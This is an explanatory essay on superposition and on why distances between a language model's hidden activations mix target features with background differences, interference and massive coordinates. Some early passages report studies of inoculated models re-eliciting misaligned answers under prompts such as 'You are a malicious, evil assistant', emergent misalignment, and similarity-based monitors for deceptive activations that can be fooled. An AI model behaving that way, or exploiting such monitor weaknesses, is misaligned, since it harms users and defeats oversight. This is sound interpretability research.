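# Superposition and the distance between hidden activations

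## Features, superposition and distances between activations

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a vector called the hidden activation, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. Researchers often use the distance between two prompts' vectors at the same layer to measure how similarly the model treats the prompts. This distance takes one line of code to compute and requires no theory of what the numbers mean. It is harder to determine how much the distance reveals about the model's behaviour. A single vector carries information about many properties of the prompt, and many networks appear to store this information in superposition, which means that a layer represents more properties of the input than it has coordinates.

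*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) applied such a measure to a safety problem. Inoculation prompting is a kind of fine-tuning in which every training example shows some bad behaviour and opens with an instruction that asks for it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without that instruction, the fine-tuned model mostly doesn't show the behaviour. Inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time under an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the malicious one. Other prompts also bring the behaviour back, and it isn't possible to tell reliably from their wording which ones will.

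To predict the triggers, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and computed its cosine similarity to the average activation over the training examples. Across prompts, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers. Similarity between the prompt texts, measured with a separate embedding model, had a correlation of 0.67 with that rate. In a second experiment, where the unwanted behaviour was answering in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activation similarity and −0.24 for text similarity. These correlations do not establish that activation similarity has anything to do with the cause of the behaviour, but they explain why people like the method.

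The activation at the last token also reflects the user's question, so Kwon and colleagues averaged the similarity over a set of questions to get one score per system prompt. Averaging reduces the effect of any particular question, but it doesn't remove the effect of other differences between two system prompts, such as subject or tone, which can also change the similarity.

*Metaphor-Induced Algorithmic Steering* (2026), a study of how metaphors in a prompt change the code that a language model writes, has numbers for this kind of mixing. It compares activation similarity across pairs of examples with two labels: whether the pair shows the same procedural behaviour, and whether both examples come from the same source set. At layer 24 the agreement was 0.550 for behaviour and 0.301 for source. Behaviour comes out ahead, yet the same similarity also tracks where the examples came from. (Some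 of the 0.301 may be behaviour in disguise, if the two labels overlap.)

### The linear sparse-feature model

The individual coordinates of an activation vector, called neurons, are often poor units of meaning because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which much later work builds on, cites the best-known evidence for this approach, from word embeddings (vectors that represent single words). Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

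A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that, by assumption, has its own direction in activation space. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its features might include that the text is about tennis, that it names Djokovic, that it names Nadal, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive. Each feature has a coefficient, a number for how strongly it is present, and the activation is the sum of the directions weighted by their coefficients:

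$$h = Wz = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_n w_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation, with $d$ coordinates. The vector $z$ lists the coefficients of all $n$ features, and the columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions, which for simplicity have length 1. Only the last step, from coefficients to activation, is linear. The network may need many nonlinear steps to compute from text that a victory was decisive.

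The model also assumes sparsity. Most texts have nothing to do with any given subject, such as Wimbledon or Djokovic, so most coefficients are zero on most inputs. Formally, $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries, with $k$ far smaller than $n$.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the equation suggests. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) allows any function from texts to numbers. Elhage and colleagues find that too loose because it would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat" or "car". They lean towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. The choice matters because the same activations can be linear in one set of features and nonlinear in another. Peng and colleagues partly resolve this by proving that no other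 equally economical set of directions fits the same activations if the sparse model holds exactly, the directions are well spread, and the inputs combine the features richly enough.

### More features than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal when they are at a right angle, so their inner product is zero. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Since a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, some of the feature directions must then overlap. The Gram matrix $G = W^\top W$ records these overlaps, with the inner product of $w_i$ and $w_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For orthogonal directions of length 1, $G$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Under superposition, some of the off-diagonal entries must be nonzero.

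Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours in a plane. Let red have the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, so that the three unit vectors are 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have an inner product of $-1/2$, and no arrangement of three unit vectors in the plane can bring the largest overlap below 1/2 in size. When all three colours can be active, different colours can share a point. A dark red with coefficients $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and a salmon with coefficients $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ are both represented by $(1/3, 0)$, so no later computation could distinguish them. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. If at most two colours are ever active together, each point represents only one combination of coefficients.

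In high-dimensional spaces the overlaps can be much smaller. The general limit, known as the Welch–Rankin bound, puts the largest overlap among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions at no less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.015. A typical pair of random directions has an overlap close to that, roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, although *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, points out that some pairs overlap more by chance. A trained network's directions need not be random.

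Garg and colleagues work out how many features such a layer can hold if a linear readout, a weighted sum of the neurons, must recover every coefficient to within a fixed error. For $n$ features with $k$ active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log n$ dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Because this number grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons. The main constraint is the number of features active at once, since the required dimension grows with its square.

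*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition if the feature directions are orthogonal but not aligned with the coordinate axes. This misalignment doesn't affect comparisons between activations, because rotating all the activations together leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged.

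### Measuring the distance

A whole-vector distance uses all the coordinates of the two activations. The usual choices are the Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, and one minus the cosine similarity, where the cosine similarity is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\|h - h'\| = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (h_j - h'_j)^2} \qquad\qquad \cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

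The table uses the colour directions to compare an input that is red with coefficient 1, and so has the activation $(1, 0)$, with four other inputs.

| Second input | Activation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| red 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| red 1, green 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.5 |
| green 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.73 | −0.5 |
| red 3, green 2, blue 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the red and adding some green are equally large changes in Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so doubling the red has no effect on it. The third row shows the effect of overlap. Pure red and pure green share no feature, and if their directions were orthogonal, the distance would be 1.41 and the cosine 0. They are further apart because the angle between them is 120 degrees. In the last row, the two inputs differ in all three coefficients but the distance is zero,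 which is the salmon problem at three times the scale. The problem should be much less severe in a real layer with thousands of dimensions and sparse coefficients, but the example shows that nearby activations don't guarantee similar features.

Elhage and colleagues warned that superposition can mislead someone who looks for manipulative behaviour by checking whether an input's activation has a high cosine similarity to the activations of known deceptive examples. Under superposition, unrelated features can have positive inner products with each other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, state that the inner product of two activations equals $z^\top G z'$, so it depends on the Gram matrix $G$ as well as on the coefficients $z$ and $z'$. Their main interest is in comparing different networks, but the identity also holds for two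 inputs to one model.

### Sparse autoencoders

If overlapping directions cause trouble, one could try to undo the packing and compare coefficients. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the usual form, in which an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a code $a$ and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{h}$:

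$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and sets most entries to zero, and the two $b$ vectors are constant offsets. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping $a$ sparse, either through a penalty or by retaining only the largest few entries. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one latent, and the whole vector is the SAE code of the input.

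Latents and features are worth naming separately, even though the decoder equation looks much like $h = Wz$. A feature belongs to the model under study, whereas a latent belongs to the SAE trained afterwards and may match one feature, a fragment of one or a blend of several. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers film franchise. A larger SAE, with 131,072 latents, had separate latents for these. Some authors use one word for both latents and features. In *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, a "feature" is the activation of a single latent.

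### How far the model holds

In a toy network, the experimenter creates the features and can read off their directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's features and their directions, so the sparse linear model is only a hypothesis there. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

Peng and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a postulate and test what follows from it. If SAEs of different sizes all approximate one underlying set of features, many of the directions in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. They trained SAEs on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This is decent evidence that the SAEs are finding something stable, but weaker evidence that they are finding the model's own features, because the threshold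 for a match was a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and because a direction can recur without the model using it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that findings so far are negative on whether fitted directions recover the model's features rather than mixtures of them.

There is also some evidence that the sparse linear model fits activations poorly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4's loss rose to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An imperfectly trained SAE would produce such a gap even if the sparse linear model were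 exactly right, so the result does not refute that model, but it shows how much a very large sparse dictionary can leave out.

Anything derived from $h = Wz$ therefore applies to a layer only to the extent that the sparse linear model describes that layer. The distance between two activations also depends on whatever the model misses in them.

Suppose the description is good enough, and a researcher wants the distance to reflect one target feature, such as whether a system prompt invokes a malicious persona. The two prompts being compared will usually differ in many background features too. A distance between whole vectors combines all of these differences, even if the feature directions are orthogonal, and overlaps between directions add further terms. This raises the questions of what the distance combines and in what proportions, and whether comparing SAE codes instead of raw activations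 gives a similarity that is more informative about what the model will do.

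## What the distance between two activation vectors adds up

Under the linear sparse-feature model, it is possible to write out exactly what a Euclidean distance combines. Suppose two inputs have coefficients $z$ and $z'$, and let $D = z - z'$ be the difference. A feature that is equally strong in both inputs has $D_i = 0$ and drops out. The two activations differ by the vector $WD$, and multiplying out its squared length gives

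$$\|h - h'\|^2 = D^\top G D = \underbrace{\sum_i \|w_i\|^2 D_i^2}_{\text{aggregation}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} D_i D_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)}_{\text{interference}}$$

The first sum, aggregation, has one term for each feature on which the inputs differ. None of these terms is negative, so they cannot cancel each other. The second sum, interference, has one term for each pair of differing features, and the size of the term depends on how much the two features' directions overlap. If all directions are orthogonal, interference is zero.

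Interference can be positive or negative. Suppose two features have directions with a positive inner product. Interference increases the distance between the activations if both features are present in the first input and absent from the second, and decreases it if each input has one of them. The colour directions from the previous section show how large interference can get in a small space. Between pure red and pure green, aggregation is 2 and interference is 1, so the squared distance is 3. Between red with coefficient 1 and the mixture of red 3, green 2 and blue 2, aggregation is 12 and interference is −12, which is why the distance was zero.

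### A worked example

For a larger example, suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, the feature directions are independent random vectors of length 1, and every coefficient is 0 or 1, a simplification that Ivanitskiy and colleagues also use. Inputs A, B and C share 10 common features, and each has 10 more of its own. Only A and C have the target feature. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in a network.

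A and B differ in 21 features, and A and C differ in 20. Each differing feature adds 1 to the aggregation term. The interference term averages zero because random directions are as likely to overlap negatively as positively, so the expected squared distance is 21 between A and B and 20 between A and C. The target feature accounts for 1/21 of the expected squared distance between A and B, and background features account for the rest.

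Interference averages zero but is rarely zero for a particular pair of inputs. The inner product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has variance $1/d$. With $k$ differing features there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the sum includes each pair twice, so the standard deviation of the interference is

$$\sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2k(k-1)}{d}}$$

For $k = 21$ and $d = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.92. That is 4% of the total squared distance but nearly as large as the target's contribution of 1. It grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the target's contribution stays the same, so it passes 1 near $k = \sqrt{d/2}$, which is about 22 differing features in 1,000 dimensions and 45 in 4,096.

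Whether A is closer to B or to C depends on the difference between the two squared distances. This difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.1, after accounting for A's own features entering both distances. Interference alone would therefore make A look closer to B, the input without the target, in about 18% of cases.

A trained network has fixed feature directions, so the same two inputs always produce the same interference. "Noise" is therefore a slightly loose word for it, but it behaves like noise across many pairs of inputs, because the features that differ vary from pair to pair.

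The calculation also depends on the overlaps being random, which has some indirect support. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined the final weight matrix of language models, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap between its rows was roughly one over the number of dimensions, as it would be for random directions. However, those rows correspond to tokens, not to features in a hidden layer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have a theorem about equiangular tight frames, which are highly regular arrangements in which all overlaps have the same size. If such a frame has more than $d + 1$ directions, at most one of them has overlaps that are predominantly positive or predominantly negative. Mixed signs make it easier for interference terms to cancel.

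Real features might well be less random than this. Related features could have similar directions and also tend to appear in the same texts, and their interference terms would then reinforce each other. If A's ten features all had overlaps of 0.1 with one another, those overlaps would add 9 to A's squared distance from any input that lacked the features. This is about ten times the random noise, so in a real model I would most want to check for systematic overlap.

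### When the number of differences varies

So far every pair has had about the same number of differing features, but that number will vary between freely chosen pairs of prompts. Suppose the number of differing background features follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20, as it does when many unlikely differences occur independently. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The squared distance then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 from aggregation and about 0.9 from interference, while the target still contributes 1.

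Under these assumptions, two inputs that share the target are farther apart than two that differ in it about 44% of the time, so distance is not much better than a coin toss at telling which pair shares the target. With perfectly orthogonal features, this would happen 41% of the time, and the two distances would tie in another 6% of cases.

Aggregation therefore contributes much more spread than interference here. With a Poisson mean of $\lambda$, the spread is about $\sqrt{\lambda}$ from aggregation and $\lambda\sqrt{2/d}$ from interference. These are equal at $\lambda = d/2$, so in 1,000 dimensions the inputs would have to differ in about 500 background features for random interference to contribute as much as aggregation. The Poisson assumption probably understates the spread from aggregation because real features co-occur, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own assumption of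 uncorrelated features. For example, a prompt about tennis activates a whole group of tennis features at once.

Researchers can reduce the spread by comparing matched prompts that differ in a small, fixed number of ways. This removes most of the variation from aggregation and leaves interference as the main source of noise. Averaging over many pairs also helps if the background differences are unrelated to the target. But if malicious system prompts are also longer or ruder than harmless ones, the average distance will include the effects of length and rudeness no matter how many pairs are averaged.

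### How much of the problem is superposition

Most of the mismatch between distance and target in this example would remain without superposition. If the layer were wide enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction, the squared distances would be exactly 21 and 20, and the target would still be only 1 part in 21.

Superposition adds the cross terms and makes it harder to isolate one feature's contribution to the distance. If each feature had its own neuron, the researcher could compare A, B and C on the target's neuron alone. If the feature directions were orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, the researcher could rotate the coordinates to give the target its own axis.

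With more features than dimensions, no rotation can do this for every feature. A few features may still keep a neuron to themselves, as Liu and colleagues allow, but in general any set of neurons that responds to the target will respond to background features too. (A projection onto the target's own direction suffers less from this than a choice of neurons does, though it still picks up some overlap.)

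Information about the target may still be recoverable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes two sparse features that share one dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly as the features become sparser. Selecting or reweighting coordinates is linear, so it cannot separate the features as well.

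### Features with unequal weight

The example gave every direction length 1. In general, a feature contributes $\|w_i\|^2 D_i^2$ to aggregation, so tripling the length of its direction multiplies its contribution by nine. If the target's direction had length 3, the target would contribute 9 of the 29 units between A and B. At length 1/3, it would contribute about half a percent of the total.

These weights don't necessarily reflect how much the network relies on each feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, an easy linear function of the input and a hard nonlinear one. It classified new inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The average squared distance between the activations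 for two independently drawn inputs is twice the total variance, so the easy feature also contributed about ten times as much as the hard one to the average squared distance.

The gap arose partly because features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which can spread the feature's variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, so the effect is probably not limited to one small network.

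The same bias can mislead comparisons between networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the original study of the effect, compared networks by the similarity of their activations on a common set of inputs. Two networks computing the same kind of nonlinear function could look less similar to each other than each did to a network computing only simple linear functions. Similarly, two inputs to one model can differ in something the model uses fully but represents weakly, and that difference then adds little to the distance between their activations.

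### Coordinates that dominate the distance

A squared distance is also a sum over coordinates, so a few coordinates with very large values can take it over. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in four early transformer language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split cosine similarity into the contribution of each coordinate,

$$\cos(h, h') = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{h_j h'_j}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

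and averaged the contributions over random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied 99% or more of the expected similarity. In its final layer, that coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

A large coordinate that never changed would raise every cosine similarity without affecting which pairs looked most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates and checked how well the remaining ones explained the original similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, after one coordinate was removed, the new cosine similarities explained 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Euclidean distance also depended heavily on a few coordinates in some layers. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the distances after removing three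 coordinates explained 0.2% of the variance in the original distances, whereas in BERT's final layer removing five made almost no difference.

Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect on predictions. The mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Much of the information in these rogue dimensions was about whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

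Later language models have even more extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that two fixed coordinates of LLaMA2-7B reach values in the thousands at the first token in the text and at the first full stop or line break, while the median size is about 0.2. Setting four of these values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages left it at 69%. The model needs the large values, but evidently not their small variations from one input to the next.

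Euclidean distance includes those variations. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest had a standard deviation of 83. The ordinary coordinates that Sun and colleagues list had standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6. If the rest of the 4,096 coordinates vary by similar amounts, the two massive ones make up about 95% of the average squared distance between tokens that carry them. That percentage is extrapolated from a handful of listed coordinates, but even if it is considerably off, the two massive coordinates would still account for most of the squared distance.

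Comparing activations at the last token of a prompt often avoids the problem, since most tokens do not have massive activations, but an average over all tokens includes the first token, which does. In some models, including Mistral-7B, massive activations also appear at commas, line breaks and words such as "and". Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier features, none of them among the massive coordinates, and choosing a different token would not necessarily avoid their effect.

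The severity varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In models with large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions there could account for 50 to 90% of the variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a more moderate concentration, with the largest coordinate holding about 9% of the total variance on average (1 to 17% across models) and the top five together holding about 19%. By the relation between variance and squared distance, these are also their shares of the average squared distance, so the top five coordinates would distort a distance but not determine it.

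The distance also depends on the layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, then carry them forward. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single input coordinate to one feed-forward block controls whether they appear. Distances measured before that point would not include them. It is less clear why training produces them. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link them to resistance against small perturbations of the input.

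In the expansion above, a dominant coordinate behaves like a feature with a very long direction vector along one neuron. It is an extreme case of unequal weights in aggregation, and it could also occur without superposition because it doesn't require features to overlap.

### What cosine similarity changes

The squared Euclidean distance splits into a part that depends on the difference in length, which cosine similarity ignores, and a part that depends on the angle:

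$$\|h - h'\|^2 = \big(\|h\| - \|h'\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|h\|\,\|h'\|\,\big(1 - \cos(h, h')\big)$$

Differences in length can outweigh differences in direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the distance between a prompt and the average training prompt to predict how harmfully a model would answer after fine-tuning on harmful data. When they measured distance as one minus cosine similarity, closer prompts got more harmful answers. With Euclidean distance, the relation reversed for a Gemma-3 model trained on insecure code. That model's activations had an average length of about 62,000 and varied widely in length, but their cosine similarities all lay between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance therefore reflected length almost entirely, and its rank correlation with length was 0.99.

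If all activations have the same length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs by closeness in the same order but space them differently. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect activations, notes that an angle of 30 degrees gives three times the Euclidean distance of an angle of 10 degrees, while the cosines are 0.866 and 0.985. In its experiments, a single typo turned the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, compared with a baseline of about 35 degrees between different prompts. The typo hardly changed the activation's length, so using cosine similarity, which ignores length, would remove almost none of the typo's effect.

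Cosine similarity also has the weakness that, unlike Euclidean distance, it depends on the features both inputs share. In the worked example, ignoring interference, the cosine is 0.49 for A–B and 0.52 for A–C. If the inputs had 100 common features instead of 10, the cosines would be 0.905 and 0.910, while the squared distances would remain 21 and 20. The shared features push all the similarities towards 1, so the target changes them less.

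A massive activation at the same coordinate in both vectors produces an extreme form of this effect. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that two vectors converge in direction as a coordinate they share grows, regardless of their other coordinates. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares how language models represent negation in different languages. Massive coordinates substantially inflated the similarity between languages in two Gemma-3 models, and the study set them to zero before computing any cosines.

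Subtracting the average activation from every vector removes the constant part of such coordinates but leaves their variation in place. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the average cancels. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this was not enough for the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked better. It brought cosine similarities between words closer to human judgements in nearly all layers, except the early layers of BERT.

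Standardisation gives the coordinates equal variance, but it does not separate the features. In the worked example, the random directions spread each feature over all 1,000 coordinates. If the layer represented many such features, the coordinates would already have similar variances. Dividing them by their standard deviations would barely change their relative weights, and the target would still make up about 1/21 of the squared distance between A and B.

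## How toy models show interference distorting distances

The calculations so far assumed random feature directions, but training may well arrange them differently. This is easiest to check in a toy model, where the researcher knows every feature and its direction and can compare the distance between two activations with the true difference between the inputs.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues built the toy model that most later work adapts. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ coefficients, one per feature, so it plays the part of $z$ in the earlier equations. Each coefficient is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a smaller number of dimensions $d$ and then tries to rebuild it:

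$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The vector $b$, called the bias, adds a constant to each feature's estimate. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The network uses the same matrix $W$ to write the features into $h$ and to read them back. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Gx + b)$, where $G = W^\top W$ is the Gram matrix. The overlaps that distort distances therefore also cause errors in the output, so the training loss penalizes them to some extent.

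### What the network stores as features become rarer

One experiment used 20 features in 5 dimensions, each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features orthogonal directions. It mapped the other fifteen to the zero vector and used the bias to fill in their average values.

As sparsity rose, the network began to store less important features too, at first in antipodal pairs (two features with exactly opposite directions). The most important features each kept their own dimension at first. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions, some of the overlaps were positive, and negative biases appeared. Elhage and colleagues saw similar results with 80 features in 20 dimensions. A version without the ReLU stored no more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

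In a toy model with 5 features and 2 dimensions, the arrangement of the feature directions depends on how sparse the inputs are. With dense inputs, the two most important features sit at a right angle. At 80% sparsity, four features form two antipodal pairs and the fifth is not represented. At 90% sparsity, all five are represented and their directions form a pentagon.

The missing features also affect distances. If $w_i$ has length zero, feature $i$ adds nothing to aggregation or interference, so two inputs that differ only in missing features have identical activations.

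### Why the ReLU makes some overlap cheap

When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain only one feature. For inputs with a single feature at strength 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \; + \; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls when the network stores more features well. The second measures interference, which arises when feature $i$ is active and the network's estimate of feature $j$ is wrongly above zero. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ have a negative inner product, the estimate of feature $j$ would be negative, but the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss on these inputs. A slightly negative bias can remove the effect of small positive overlaps in the same way, but it also lowers the estimates of features that are present.

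Without the ReLU, the second sum would contain $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, so overlap of either sign would increase the loss. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain why the linear version never represents more features than it has dimensions.

Distances between hidden activations are measured before the toy model applies its ReLU, so the ReLU can't remove interference from them. If two features point in opposite directions, their interference adds no error to the output on inputs with a single active feature. But their unit-length activations are 2 apart, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal directions.

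### Distances in the pentagon

In a later experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave all five features the same importance and made each one active 5% of the time. Training in two dimensions arranged the feature directions in a regular pentagon. Their lengths aren't exactly 1, because they compensate for a slight negative bias. If we simplify by setting the lengths to 1, neighbouring features, which are 72 degrees apart, have an overlap of 0.31, and features two steps apart around the pentagon have an overlap of −0.81.

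The table shows the distances calculated from these angles, with every active feature at strength 1. Distance in feature space is the distance between the two lists of coefficients, which would equal the distance between the activations if all feature directions were orthogonal.

| Active in first input | Active in second input | Distance in feature space | Distance between activations | Cosine between activations |
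|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.90 | −0.81 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1.73 | 2.62 | −1 |
| all five | none | 2.24 | 0 | undefined |

The first two rows compare inputs with one feature each. All such pairs are equally far apart in feature space, but their activations are 1.18 apart if the two features are neighbours in the pentagon and 1.90 apart otherwise. Someone who saw only the activations might conclude that feature 1 is related in meaning to feature 2 and opposed to feature 3, but the features are independent by construction.

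The distortion is worse in the fourth row. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so an input containing 1 and 3 is only 0.38 from an input containing only 2, even though the two inputs share no features. In the expansion of the squared distance, aggregation is 3 and interference is −2.85. The inputs containing only feature 1 or only feature 3 are both farther away, at a distance of 1, so a nearest-neighbour search among the single-feature inputs would wrongly return feature 2.

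Cosine similarity cannot distinguish the two activations, because they point in exactly the same direction. If feature 2 had strength 0.62 instead of 1, the activations would be identical, like those of the dark red and the salmon.

### Why collisions barely raise the training loss

The smallest case is the earlier example of two sparse features that share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* assumes that each is active with probability $p$, always at strength 1. The ReLU readout is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected total error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting zero for the other has an expected error of $p$. Sharing the dimension therefore has a lower expected error whenever $p$ is below 1/2, and at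 $p = 0.05$ the error is ten times smaller.

The same reasoning applies to the pentagon. If each of five independent features is active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs are empty, 20% contain one feature, and only 2.3% contain two or more. About 1.1% contain exactly two features that are not neighbours, which can be mistaken for the feature between them. The output can be badly wrong on those inputs. For example, when features 1 and 3 are at full strength and the bias is zero, the network outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2. But the loss is averaged over all inputs, so these rare ones get little weight.

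A researcher's test inputs may be distributed quite differently from the training data. Suppose a researcher tests whether distance reflects feature 1 by combining it with each of the other features in turn. Every test input then contains two features, but only 2.3% of the training inputs did. A collision that hardly affected the training loss could therefore appear in a large share of the comparisons.

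On single-feature inputs the network's output can be right while the distance is still distorted. Suppose the pentagon directions have length 1.20 and every bias is −0.45. A single feature at strength 1 then comes back as exactly 1, with zeros for the other four. The outputs for any two such inputs are 1.41 apart, as they should be, but the hidden activations are 1.41 apart for neighbours and 2.29 apart for the rest. The ReLU filters out the interference one step after the point where the researcher measures the distance. (Filtering doesn't help with exact collisions, because the output depends on the input only through $h$.)

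### Larger toy models

Two dimensions leave little room for features, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. Features still formed small shapes, including antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Different shapes occupied orthogonal parts of the space, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. If 30 dimensions held 60 features in antipodal pairs, each feature would overlap with only one of the other 59. For two randomly chosen single-feature inputs, interference would usually not distort the distance between their hidden activations.

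Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly specific to their model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives some support for this, describing a related model with a quadratic loss in which features can form one large overlapping block instead of small polytopes.

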